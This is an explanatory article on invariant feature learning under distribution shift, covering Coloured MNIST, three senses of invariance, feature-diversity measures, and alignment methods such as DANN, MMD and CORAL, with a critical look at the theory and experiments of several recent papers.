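# Invariant feature learning and feature diversity under distribution shift

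## What are invariant features, and how is feature diversity measured?

Invariant feature learning is a family of methods that train a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it relies only on patterns that hold in all of them. Researchers hope the model will then also work on sources it wasn't trained on, such as a hospital with different scanners or a wildlife camera in another forest. In *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, Slavutsky and Blei (2026) date the interest in this problem to 2016 work on causal inference by Jonas Peters and colleagues. Other researchers worry instead that a model will end up with too few features, so they try to make it learn a wide range first.

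Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to handle. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can score well by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in training but its relation to the label changes elsewhere. The shape of the animal is an invariant feature, because its relation to the label stays the same.

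### Training on several domains

A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. Many papers say "environment" instead. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes a model for such data as a featuriser followed by a classifier. The featuriser turns an input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called features. The classifier, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into a prediction.

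Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts both parts to minimise the average loss over the training examples,

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the whole model, xᵢ an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. ERM pools the examples and ignores which domain each one came from. That is harmless if future data follow the same distribution as the pool. If they do not, pooling throws away something valuable, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out: a comparison between domains is what could reveal which patterns are stable.

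Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on several labelled domains so that it does well on a new one, without using any data from the new domain. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, distinguishes this from domain adaptation by access to the target domain. In domain adaptation, the developer already has target data, typically without labels. For example, a hospital might supply a thousand unlabelled scans before the model goes live, which the developer can compare directly with the training data. In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data to compare, so every method has to assume that some property of the training domains will carry over, and the methods differ mainly in which property they assume.

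### The running example: Coloured MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), their method for finding features on which the same classifier is the best choice in every training domain. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and gave images of 0 to 4 the provisional label 0 and images of 5 to 9 the provisional label 1. They then flipped a random quarter of these labels, so the digit class matches the final label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour matches the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

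Two simple rules show what is at stake.

| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Predict from digit class only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With training domains of equal size, predicting the label from colour is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate in the test, while predicting it from digit class is 75% accurate in both. Combining the two features does not improve training accuracy over colour alone. When they predict different labels, colour is right more often, because colour is right and digit class wrong on 0.85 × 0.25 = 21% of all training images, while the reverse holds on 0.15 × 0.75 = 11%. No rule based on these two features can therefore do better in training than always following colour, which gives 85%.

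Results from real networks are close to these calculations. An ERM network reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test domain. The small training gain above 85% can only come from memorising individual images, and the test accuracy above 10% suggests that digit shape had some influence on the predictions. A network given only greyscale versions of the images, and so unable to use colour, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test domain.

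The training data contain a clue that colour is unreliable, but ERM does not use it. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, while the digit class matches it 75% of the time in both.

Coloured MNIST is an extreme example. Of the seven image datasets in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark, it is the only one in which they think the domain affects how images map to labels. In the others, the look of the images changes, for instance from photograph to sketch, but a picture of a dog is still labelled as a dog. Success on Coloured MNIST is therefore weak evidence about these more ordinary shifts.

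### Three meanings of "invariant"

Papers in this field use "invariant" for at least three properties. Here Z denotes the features, Y the label and D the domain.

- **Equal P(Z).** The features have the same distribution in every value of D, whatever the labels are. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, call this marginal invariance and describe it as the form that researchers most often pursue.
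- **Equal P(Z|Y).** Within each class, the features have the same distribution in every domain. Sick patients look alike across hospitals, and so do healthy ones. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021) defines it separately from equal P(Z), as class-conditioned invariance.
- **Equal P(Y|Z).** A given feature value means the same thing for the label in every domain. This is the sense in which digit class is an invariant feature and colour is not, and it is the property that IRM aims for.

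To illustrate the differences, suppose two hospitals each examine 100 patients, and the only feature is whether the X-ray shows a shadow.

| | Shadow, ill | Shadow, healthy | No shadow, ill | No shadow, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Hospital B | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 |

In both hospitals, 80% of patients with a shadow and 10% of those without one are ill. P(Y|Z) is therefore the same in both, so a classifier that learned these probabilities in A can use them in B. P(Z) differs, because half the patients in A have a shadow but only a fifth of those in B do. P(Z|Y) also differs, since 89% of the ill patients in A have a shadow, compared with 67% in B.

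Now change the counts.

| | Shadow, ill | Shadow, healthy | No shadow, ill | No shadow, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Hospital B | 16 | 16 | 4 | 64 |

Here, 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients have a shadow in each hospital, so P(Z|Y) is the same in both. But the illness is rarer in B, so a patient with a shadow has a 50% chance of being ill there, compared with 80% in A. P(Y|Z) therefore differs between the hospitals, and so does P(Z), which is 50% in A and 32% in B.

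Colour in Coloured MNIST supplies the remaining case. These are the counts per 100 images, if exactly half the labels are 1.

| | Red, label 1 | Red, label 0 | Green, label 1 | Green, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Training domain 2 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Test domain | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Half the images are red in every domain, so P(Z) is the same across domains when Z is colour, and a check on P(Z) alone would accept the feature that makes the model fail. Colour and digit class together do worse on this check than either does alone, because they agree on 65% of images in the first training domain and 70% in the second, so their joint distribution differs. A penalty on differences in P(Z) would therefore discourage a network from keeping both features but let it keep colour, the more accurate of the two in training.

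If each label is equally common in every domain, equal P(Z|Y) implies the other two properties, because the label frequencies and the feature distribution within each label determine the joint distribution of Z and Y. Digit class in Coloured MNIST has all three properties for this reason. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that a method that matches P(Z|Y) could in principle do as well as IRM on their task, though it would fail if the mix of digits changed between domains.

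If the label shares differ, the properties cannot all hold together. Equal P(Z) and equal P(Y|Z) would imply equal label shares, so a feature cannot have both. *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations* (2021) accordingly states that features can align both the marginal and the conditional distribution if and only if the label shares are equal. A feature can have both equal P(Z|Y) and equal P(Y|Z) only if it fully determines the label. Otherwise, by Bayes' rule, the chance of illness given a shadow rises and falls with how common the illness is.

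Equal P(Z) also has a price in accuracy, which Parikh and colleagues state for demographic groups and which applies to domains in the same way. If the features have the same distribution in two hospitals, any classifier that uses only those features must diagnose illness at the same rate q in both. In a hospital where a share π of the patients are ill, the error rate is then at least |π − q|. Adding the two hospitals gives

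e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

If half the patients in A and a fifth in B are ill, requiring P(Z) to be the same in both makes the two error rates sum to at least 30 percentage points, however good the featuriser is. Requiring the same P(Z|Y) does not impose this minimum.

Requiring equal P(Y|Z) across domains has limits too. Whether a feature meets this condition depends on how the domains are defined. If someone splits a single dataset at random and calls the halves domains, every feature satisfies it, including colour. Meeting the condition also does not make a feature useful. A featuriser that outputs the same number for every image satisfies it whenever the label shares are equal across domains, and Arjovsky and colleagues remark that a prediction from no features is invariant and nearly worthless. Sometimes no feature meets this condition. Slavutsky and Blei consider pneumonia diagnoses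 from several hospitals, where the disease is the stable cause and the imaging protocol is spurious. If the hospitals also apply different diagnostic criteria, the same lungs get different labels at different hospitals, and in general no function of the X-ray can make P(Y|Z) equal.

### Measures of feature diversity

A featuriser may output hundreds of numbers per input, and many of them may carry overlapping information. Feature diversity is the number of non-redundant features among them, so researchers use measures that discount overlap instead of counting the outputs.

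One is the Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed it for collections of samples, such as the molecules or images that a generative model produces, and borrowed the idea from ecology, where a similar formula gives the effective number of species in a population. Leng, Chen and colleagues, in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, apply it to features instead. They pass a small random subset of the training data through the featuriser and measure how similar each pair of output dimensions is. For n features this gives an n × n matrix K with ones on the diagonal. If λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K/n, which always sum to one, the score is

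VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If two features are identical, every entry of K is 1, so the eigenvalues of K/2 are 1 and 0, the entropy is 0, and the score is exp(0) = 1. This means there is effectively one feature. If the two features are orthogonal, their similarity is 0, so the eigenvalues are ½ and ½, the entropy is log 2, and the score is 2. Two features that partially overlap have a score between 1 and 2.

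Effective rank is based on the same idea. It is computed from a matrix with one row per input and one column per feature. The matrix's singular values σᵢ describe how much the data vary along each independent direction. *PEIRA* (2026), a paper on learning without labels, gives the usual formula, exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values. Unlike ordinary rank, which counts every direction with any variation, effective rank gives little weight to directions with very little. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) uses it to detect "soft collapse", where the features have full rank but vary almost entirely along a few directions.

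The two measures agree at the extremes and can differ a good deal in between. For two features of equal length, with cosine similarity:

| Similarity | Ordinary rank | Vendi Score | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.22 | 1.62 |
| 0.35 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.97 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The gap arises because the eigenvalues in the Vendi Score are proportional to the squares of the singular values, which makes weak directions count for less. A score on one measure is therefore a poor guide to the score on the other. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they compared 21 diversity measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separate diversity into variety (how many groups there are), balance (how evenly the items fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the groups lie), and they found that measures differ in how well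 they track each component. Their tests used simulated vectors and text embeddings, so the ranking of measures may not carry over to the features inside an image classifier, though the warning against trusting a single number probably does.

Last-layer retraining tests whether a particular piece of information is in the features at all. The experimenter freezes the featuriser, discards the old classifier and fits a new linear one on data without the spurious correlation. For Coloured MNIST, that could mean images with random colours. Colour then predicts nothing, so a featuriser that holds only colour gives 50% accuracy, while one that holds the digit class in a form that a linear classifier can use gives close to 75%. The test separates what a network has learned from what its original classifier used. It needs labelled data without the spurious correlation, which domain generalisation does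 not supply. Leng and colleagues use the test as a proxy for the quality of the invariant features.

### Why diversity is not enough

Neither the Vendi Score nor effective rank takes the label into account. When digit class and colour in Coloured MNIST are each coded as +1 or −1, their similarity over the pooled training data is 0.35 and their Vendi Score is 1.88. Replacing digit class with coin flips reduces the similarity to zero and raises the score to 2.00, even though the model has lost the only feature that would have worked in the test domain.

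This also happens in real networks. Leng and colleagues found that an untrained, randomly initialised featuriser has an almost maximal Vendi Score. Low diversity can also be a sign of success. *Deep Tabular Representation Corrector* (2026) argues that features well suited to a prediction task tend to concentrate in a few dominant directions.

One fix is to require features to be informative as well as diverse. Leng and colleagues call a feature informative if a classifier that uses it alone achieves a low enough loss on the training distribution. One featuriser is then richer than another if it has all of the other's informative features and at least one more. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) describe much the same idea in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* as a "palette of potentially useful features". This requirement excludes the coin flips but not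 colour, because colour is highly informative in training.

Training labels alone cannot close this gap, as *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves for one popular objective. Maximal coding rate reduction uses the labels to reward features that are spread out overall but compact within each class. The proof compares two encoders that map their features to the same two perpendicular directions. One uses a stable feature that always equals the label, and the other uses an unstable feature that disagrees with the label with some small probability δ. As δ shrinks, their scores on the objective become almost identical. If the unstable feature then reverses its relation to the label, the first encoder still makes no errors, while the second is wrong nearly every time. The stable encoder scores slightly higher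 in this model, but only because its feature matches the label perfectly. In Coloured MNIST the stable feature is noisier than colour, so the same formula would give colour the higher score.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with this objective on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which 95% of the training images show the bird against its usual background. The network's accuracy was 46.8% on test images with the backgrounds swapped, and 10.9% on test images of water birds on land.

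Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reached a compatible conclusion by experiment in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They studied methods that train several classifiers to fit the same data but disagree on other data, in the hope that one of them will find the right cue. Switching from the best choice of architecture and pretraining to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and using more than two classifiers brought no meaningful gain. They measured diversity among whole classifiers, which may not behave like diversity among the features of one network. In both cases, though, many cues fit the training data, and diversity alone does not identify the one that will still work under distribution shift.

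The learned features therefore need to exclude colour while keeping the digit class, and an invariance penalty is meant to achieve this by comparing the training domains. The penalty can use only those domains, and it may target equal P(Z) across them when equal P(Y|Z) is what matters. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) warns that a method focused on making features domain-invariant may also discard useful information. When this happens, and how much it reduces accuracy, remains an open question.

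## Does aligning features across domains discard useful information?

Feature alignment can discard useful information. It trains the featuriser to produce outputs with the same distribution in every training domain. When the domains contain different proportions of each label, as is common, perfectly aligned features must lose useful information and cannot predict well in all of them. Aligning the features separately within each class removes that problem but has other drawbacks, and the evidence on how large they are is weaker than it first appears.

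### How training enforces alignment

Alignment methods minimise

classification loss + λ × mismatch,

where the mismatch measures how far the feature distributions differ between domains and λ sets how much that matters. Three measures are common.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use a second network, the discriminator, which takes the features and predicts which domain they came from. The discriminator's training reduces its own error. The featuriser's training increases the discriminator's error while reducing the classification error. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks combines these aims: it passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the discriminator's gradient by −λ on the way back. The featuriser therefore follows the gradient of

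classification loss − λ × discriminator loss.

In the hospital example, half the patients in A have a shadow on their X-ray, but only a fifth of those in B do. If the hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, a discriminator given only this feature can be right 65% of the time by labelling scans with a shadow "A" and the rest "B". Training then makes the featuriser encode the shadow less clearly, until the discriminator does no better than chance.

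Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs no second network. It compares how similar examples are within each domain with how similar they are across domains. If z and z′ are features of two examples from domain A, and u and u′ are features of two from domain B, then

MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(u, u′)] − 2E[k(z, u)].

Here k is a similarity function, usually a Gaussian that equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a Gaussian, the result is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

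CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares only the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For d features with covariance matrices C_A and C_B, the penalty is

‖C_A − C_B‖²_F / 4d²,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, describe it as matching the means too. Either way it is a looser requirement than equal P(Z), since two distributions can share a mean and a covariance and still have different shapes.

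All three measures can compare P(Z|Y) instead of P(Z). For MMD and CORAL, the developer computes a penalty for each class and adds up the penalties. For DANN, the discriminator also receives the label, so it has to distinguish sick patients in A from sick patients in B. When some labels are missing, the model's predictions can replace them. The CDAN method does this by multiplying the features by the predicted class probabilities before passing them to the discriminator.

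The choice between P(Z) and P(Z|Y) can decide which feature survives. For the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, coding each feature as +1 or −1 gives these values for ‖C_A − C_B‖²_F:

| Features kept | Whole domains compared | Compared within each class |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0 | 0.078 |
| Digit class | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.020 | 0.078 |

When CORAL compares whole domains, it does not penalise a representation that uses only colour. When it compares the domains within each class, it penalises colour but not digit class, because colour varies less around its class average in the domain where colour is more reliable.

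### The cost when label shares differ

If the distribution of features P(Z) is the same in two hospitals, any classifier that uses only those features diagnoses illness at the same rate q in both. Its error rates in the two hospitals therefore sum to at least the difference between their shares of ill patients. If 50% of patients in hospital A and 90% of those in hospital B are ill, that minimum is 0.4. Changing q between 50% and 90% lowers the minimum error in one hospital and raises it by the same amount in the other.

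| Diagnosis rate q | Minimum error, hospital A | Minimum error, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 40% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 40% | 0 |

This holds even if the illness can be diagnosed perfectly from the original scans. To match the distributions, the featuriser would have to make 40 of every 100 patients in B look healthy, or do equivalent damage in A. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the inequality for demographic groups and showed that no larger minimum holds in general. They also point out that average error can hide the damage. If hospital A supplies 95% of the training data, a diagnosis rate of 50% could add only 2 percentage points to the average error, even though 40% of diagnoses in B would be wrong.

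Real training rarely achieves exact alignment, so a more general result is useful. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that

e_A + e_B ≥ ½ (d(Y) − d(Z))²

whenever d(Y) is at least d(Z). Here d(Y) is the distance between the two domains' label distributions and d(Z) the distance between their feature distributions, each measured as the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The better the alignment, the smaller d(Z) becomes and the higher the minimum error.

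For the hospitals with 50% and 90% illness, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.147. Exact alignment therefore gives a minimum of only 0.07, far below the 0.4 from the direct argument. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, collect later versions of the result that avoid the square:

distance between labels ≤ distance between features + loss in A + loss in B.

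The total variation distance between the features is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains give to any feature event. In this example, the two error rates sum to at least 0.4 minus this distance. If the distance is 0.1, the total error is at least 0.3.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, describe the same conflict in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. They plot the features' information about the label against their information about the domain. Ideally, the features would contain full information about the label and none about the domain, but this may be impossible when the label and domain are related. In the hospital example, with equal numbers of patients, knowing whether someone is ill already reveals 0.147 bits about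 which hospital they attend, so features that identify every ill patient must reveal at least that much.

Alignment can fail even when both domains have the same label shares. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input x. In the source domain, x lies between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the upper half of that range. In the target domain, x lies between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the lower half. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain. If the featuriser adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains become uniform between 0 and 1, and P(Z) matches exactly. But every point then has opposite labels in the two domains, so any classifier on these features is wrong in exactly one domain at each point, and its two error rates sum to 1.

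In domain adaptation, the target has no labels, so training would not detect that alignment had discarded useful information about it. Domain generalisation is safer in the training domains because they all have labels, so a classifier that fails in one of them raises the training loss. This loss counteracts the alignment penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. The unseen domain has no such protection.

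### Evidence that label shares cause the damage

Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, which contain the digits in different proportions. In four transfer tasks, target accuracy rose quickly and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The result fits their theorem, but the collections differ in many ways besides their digit proportions.

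Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, ran a more direct test. They created an imbalance by keeping only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes. They also built a corrected version of DANN, which gives each source example a weight equal to its class's share in the target divided by its share in the source. The discriminator then compares domains with matching label shares. Accuracy in the target domain, in per cent, was:

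| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| Digits, imbalanced | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| Synthetic to real images (VisDA), original | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| Synthetic to real images (VisDA), imbalanced | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 |

The imbalance hardly changed accuracy without adaptation, so the smaller amount of data is unlikely to explain the results. But the imbalance cut DANN's advantage over no adaptation from 16 points to under 8 on digits, and from 13 points to 4 on VisDA. Reweighting recovered most of the loss. With the true class shares, reweighting only the alignment term raised accuracy on the imbalanced digits from 83.2% to 94.4%, whereas reweighting only the classification term gave 84.5%. This is good evidence that the alignment itself caused the loss. The researchers also observed how it did so: classes that were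 common in the target collapsed onto classes that were rare there.

These figures are limited evidence about domain generalisation because the methods used unlabelled target data, which would not be available in that setting. Each figure is also the best test accuracy at any point in training, and a developer without target labels could not have identified that point. Still, plain DANN beat no adaptation in all four rows, so alignment can improve accuracy even if it discards useful information.

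### What alignment within classes repairs

Requiring equal P(Z|Y) across domains instead of equal P(Z) removes the lower bound on error, because the feature distribution can then differ between domains as much as the label distribution does. Fairness researchers face the same choice between equalising overall rates and equalising rates within each class. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) contrasts demographic parity, where both groups receive positive predictions equally often, with equalised odds, where both groups have the same true positive and false positive rates. Equalised odds allows a perfect classifier even if the groups have different base rates.

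Tachet des Combes and colleagues turned this into a guarantee. If P(Z|Y) is the same in two domains, then for any classifier that uses those features

e_A + e_B ≤ 2 × (the highest error rate within any one class in A).

Suppose a classifier misses 5% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in a hospital where half the patients are ill. Its error rates for ill and healthy patients will be the same in a hospital where 90% are ill. The total error is 7.5% in the first hospital and 5.5% in the second. The sum is 13%, which is within the guaranteed 20% and far below the 40% that exact alignment of P(Z) would force. The guarantee has little value if the classifier does badly on some class.

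Aligning features within each class requires labels, which domain adaptation lacks in the target domain. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) lists the question of when label distributions can be aligned without those labels as an open problem. Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the proportion of each class in the target from the classifier's errors on the source and its predictions on the target. This works if P(Z|Y), the distribution of features given the class, is already the same in both domains. In domain generalisation, the training labels are available, but the practical difficulty is sample size, because a training batch may contain only one or two examples of a class from each domain, or none.

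Aligning P(Z|Y) across domains can also discard a good feature. In the hospital example, a shadow means the same chance of illness in A as in B. Predicting illness from the shadow is right for 85% of patients in A and 88% in B, and the rule transfers perfectly. But a shadow is more common among ill patients in A than in B, so the alignment penalty discourages using it. If the shadow is the featuriser's only input, exact alignment forces its output to be constant. The best remaining prediction is "healthy" for everyone, which is right for only 55% of patients in A and 76% in B.

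### Does every added domain remove information?

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that this kind of loss grows with the number of training domains. They consider a featuriser that maximises

I(Z;Y) − λ Σ I(Z;D | Y, D ∈ {i, j}),

where I(Z;Y) is the information that the features carry about the label. The sum runs over all pairs of domains i and j, and each term measures how well the features distinguish the two domains within a class. A term is zero exactly when P(Z|Y) is the same in both.

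Adding a domain to the training set adds new pairs to the sum, and no term can be negative, so the best achievable value of the objective cannot rise. If the best featuriser aligns every pair exactly, the sum is zero and the objective equals I(Z;Y), so the label information in the best aligned features cannot rise either.

The proof treats I(Z;Y) as the same quantity before and after a new domain is added. But mutual information depends on the distribution of the data, and another proof in the same appendix averages that distribution over the domains currently in the set. Under that definition, the theorem is false. Suppose there are two equally large hospitals where 90% of patients are ill, and scans reveal the illness perfectly, so the best feature is the diagnosis. It carries 0.47 bits about the label. Now add a third hospital of the same size where only 10% are ill. The diagnosis still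 has the same distribution within each class, so alignment discards nothing, but the label is much harder to predict without the scan, and the feature now carries 0.95 bits, about twice as much.

Each new domain adds conditions that an exactly aligned featuriser must meet, so the set of such featurisers can only shrink or stay the same. If label information is measured on one fixed distribution throughout, the most that any featuriser in the set retains cannot rise as domains are added. It may stay the same, and it will if some feature determines the label in every domain.

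Aligning features can discard information about the label in the training domains and still raise accuracy in a new one. Suppose a developer trains on one domain of Coloured MNIST, where colour matches the label 90% of the time. With no second domain to align, the model may keep colour, which carries 0.53 bits of information about the label in that domain, compared with 0.19 for digit class. Adding a domain where colour matches the label 80% of the time rules colour out. The features then lose most of their information about the label, but accuracy in the test domain rises from 10% when predicting from colour to 75% when predicting from digit class.

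Nguyen, Tran and colleagues also give an example in which aligning features across all domains is supposed to destroy information that aligning them within subsets of domains would keep. The example has four domains and two features, X₁ and X₂. In the first two domains, X₁ equals the label, which is +1 or −1, and X₂ is noise. In the other two, X₂ equals the label and X₁ is noise. They conclude that globally aligned features must suppress at least one of the two signals.

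But if the noise is a fair coin flip between +1 and −1, the sum X₁ + X₂ is already aligned, because within each class it is the label plus a coin flip in all four domains. The sum reveals the label whenever the two features agree, which gives 75% accuracy, and no predictor that sees only X₁ and X₂ can do better when the domains are equally common. If the image also shows which kind of domain it comes from, the featuriser can pick the right signal and output the label, which is aligned too. The example doesn't show that alignment discards useful information in either case. The shadow is a better illustration, because it is an imperfect feature whose frequency within each class varies between domains.

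### The experiments on adding domains

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues propose MESSI, a mixture of experts. A shared network processes the image, a router assigns weights to six small networks called experts, and the classifier uses the weighted combination of their outputs. Each expert aligns a class across two domains mainly when the router sends it many images of that class from both. Further loss terms make the router use few experts per image but all of them overall, and keep the experts' features different from one another.

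Rotated-Coloured MNIST was built to test the effect of using more domains. Domains differ in how far the digits are rotated and how often colour matches the label. In the test domain, the digits are upright and colour is uninformative. The total number of training images stays fixed, so adding domains increases variety without adding data. As in Coloured MNIST, label noise limits accuracy to about 75%.

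| Training domains | CORAL, weight 1 | CORAL, weight 500 | Gap | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68.45 | 59.95 | 8.50 | 74.00 |
| 9 | 71.96 | 64.89 | 7.07 | 75.31 |
| 11 | 70.44 | 67.69 | 2.75 | 74.80 |
| 13 | 71.00 | 66.17 | 4.83 | 74.10 |
| 15 | 70.20 | 62.81 | 7.39 | 74.99 |
| 17 | 69.38 | 59.78 | 9.60 | 73.45 |

With 17 domains, raising CORAL's penalty weight from 1 to 500 lowers accuracy from 69.38% to 59.78%, so too strong a penalty clearly hurts. It is less clear that the harm grows with the number of domains. The accuracy gap between the two weights widens from 11 domains to 17, as the theory would suggest, but the gap with 7 domains is nearly as wide as with 17, and the results have no error bars.

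The more serious omission is a run with the weight at zero. Neither the main results nor the full appendix tables include one, so the experiment cannot show whether mild alignment is better or worse than none. It also cannot show whether the fall from 71.96% to 69.38% at weight 1 comes from alignment or from having fewer images of each domain. MESSI's accuracy also falls over the same range, by 1.86 points. In addition, standard CORAL compares whole domains, while the theorem concerns features within a class.

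A second set of experiments does include versions without alignment. It uses PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and treats each style in turn as the unseen domain. All versions have the same mixture-of-experts architecture.

| Alignment | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| None, classification loss only | 89.1% |
| None, but with the routing and diversity terms | 86.9% |
| All domain pairs | 87.1% |
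| Randomly chosen subset of pairs | 87.0% |
| Learned subsets, without the two routing terms | 89.0% |
| Learned subsets, full method | 90.9% |

Nguyen, Tran and colleagues conclude that global alignment hurts because they get 87.1% with it and 89.1% without it. But according to their appendix, the global version keeps the extra routing and diversity terms, and those terms without any alignment give 86.9%. Against that baseline, global alignment does not hurt. Learned subsets look 3.8 points better than global alignment, but they help only in combination with the routing terms. Without those terms, they do no better than training on the classification loss alone.

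The random control is meant to test whether any sparse selection of pairs would work as well as the learned one, but it is a weak test. Among the strongest selections of each version, the random control overlapped with global alignment by 95% or more on PACS, while MESSI overlapped with it by 4%. The control is therefore close to a second run of global alignment and provides little evidence about how a truly different random subset would perform.

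The appendix has a more informative sweep over the alignment weight, because it includes a weight of zero. On one PACS split, target accuracy was 89.2% with no alignment, 91.7% at a weight of 0.01, 89.2% at 0.1, 84.1% at 1 and 16.1% at 10, which is close to guessing among the seven classes. Over the same range, a separate classifier's accuracy at identifying the domain from the features fell from 93% to 35%, where chance is 33%. At the highest weight, the features had therefore lost nearly all information about both the domain and the label. This shows that too much alignment can harm accuracy, but not that it removed features that were stable across domains. A penalty that outweighs the classification loss can cause the same collapse simply by driving the featuriser towards a constant.

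MESSI also scored higher on iWildCam, a wildlife dataset with 243 training cameras. Its macro F1 score, which averages performance over species, was 33.2 on unseen cameras, compared with 28.0 and 26.7 for two other mixtures of experts. The comparison includes no globally aligned model, so it doesn't show whether the benefit comes from aligning subsets in particular or from alignment in general.

### What the features need to keep

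Vuong and colleagues define a successful model as one that is optimal in every domain, seen or unseen, and derive two necessary conditions for success. The model must be optimal in each training domain, and its featuriser must retain all the information in the input about the invariant features, though it may keep other information as well. They prove that a classifier that is optimal in every domain can be built on a featuriser if and only if the featuriser retains all the information about the invariant features.

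Alignment aims for a stricter condition, that features contain only what is invariant. Combined with optimal training performance, this would be sufficient for success, but nobody can verify it from a handful of domains. Vuong and colleagues argue that pursuing it can violate a necessary condition. Their main example is domains with different proportions of each label, where alignment conflicts with accuracy and so prevents the model from being optimal even on the training domains. Their analysis describes what is possible in principle, since it assumes unlimited data from each training domain and that the training domains together cover every value of the causal features.

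They also report results for an "information bottleneck", which penalises all the information the features contain about the input, regardless of domain. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 on PACS lowered accuracy on unseen sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%, but on unseen photographs only from 97.7% to 97.5%. Sketches lack the colour and texture of photographs, so a model that keeps only a few cues is more likely to be missing the ones it needs for sketches.

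### Ways to limit the loss

One remedy is to align only examples that should look alike. MESSI learns which domains to align for each class. Vuong and colleagues group examples by the model's predicted label probabilities and align the domains within each group. In the shadow example, the groups would be patients with a shadow and patients without one. Within each group, the share of ill patients is the same in A and B, so alignment no longer forces errors due to differing label shares. The featuriser can also keep the shadow, which alignment within classes would reject.

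The guarantee depends on the predictions already being optimal in every training domain, which is the goal of training. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife camera images, the method reached 49.5%, compared with 46.7% for DANN and 46.1% for ordinary training. But on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, it trailed DANN, with 76.4% to DANN's 78.6%. Vuong and colleagues write that their method beats every baseline on every dataset, but their own table contradicts this. A drawback of MESSI is that its main version takes about six times as long to train as a standard mixture of experts with the same backbone.

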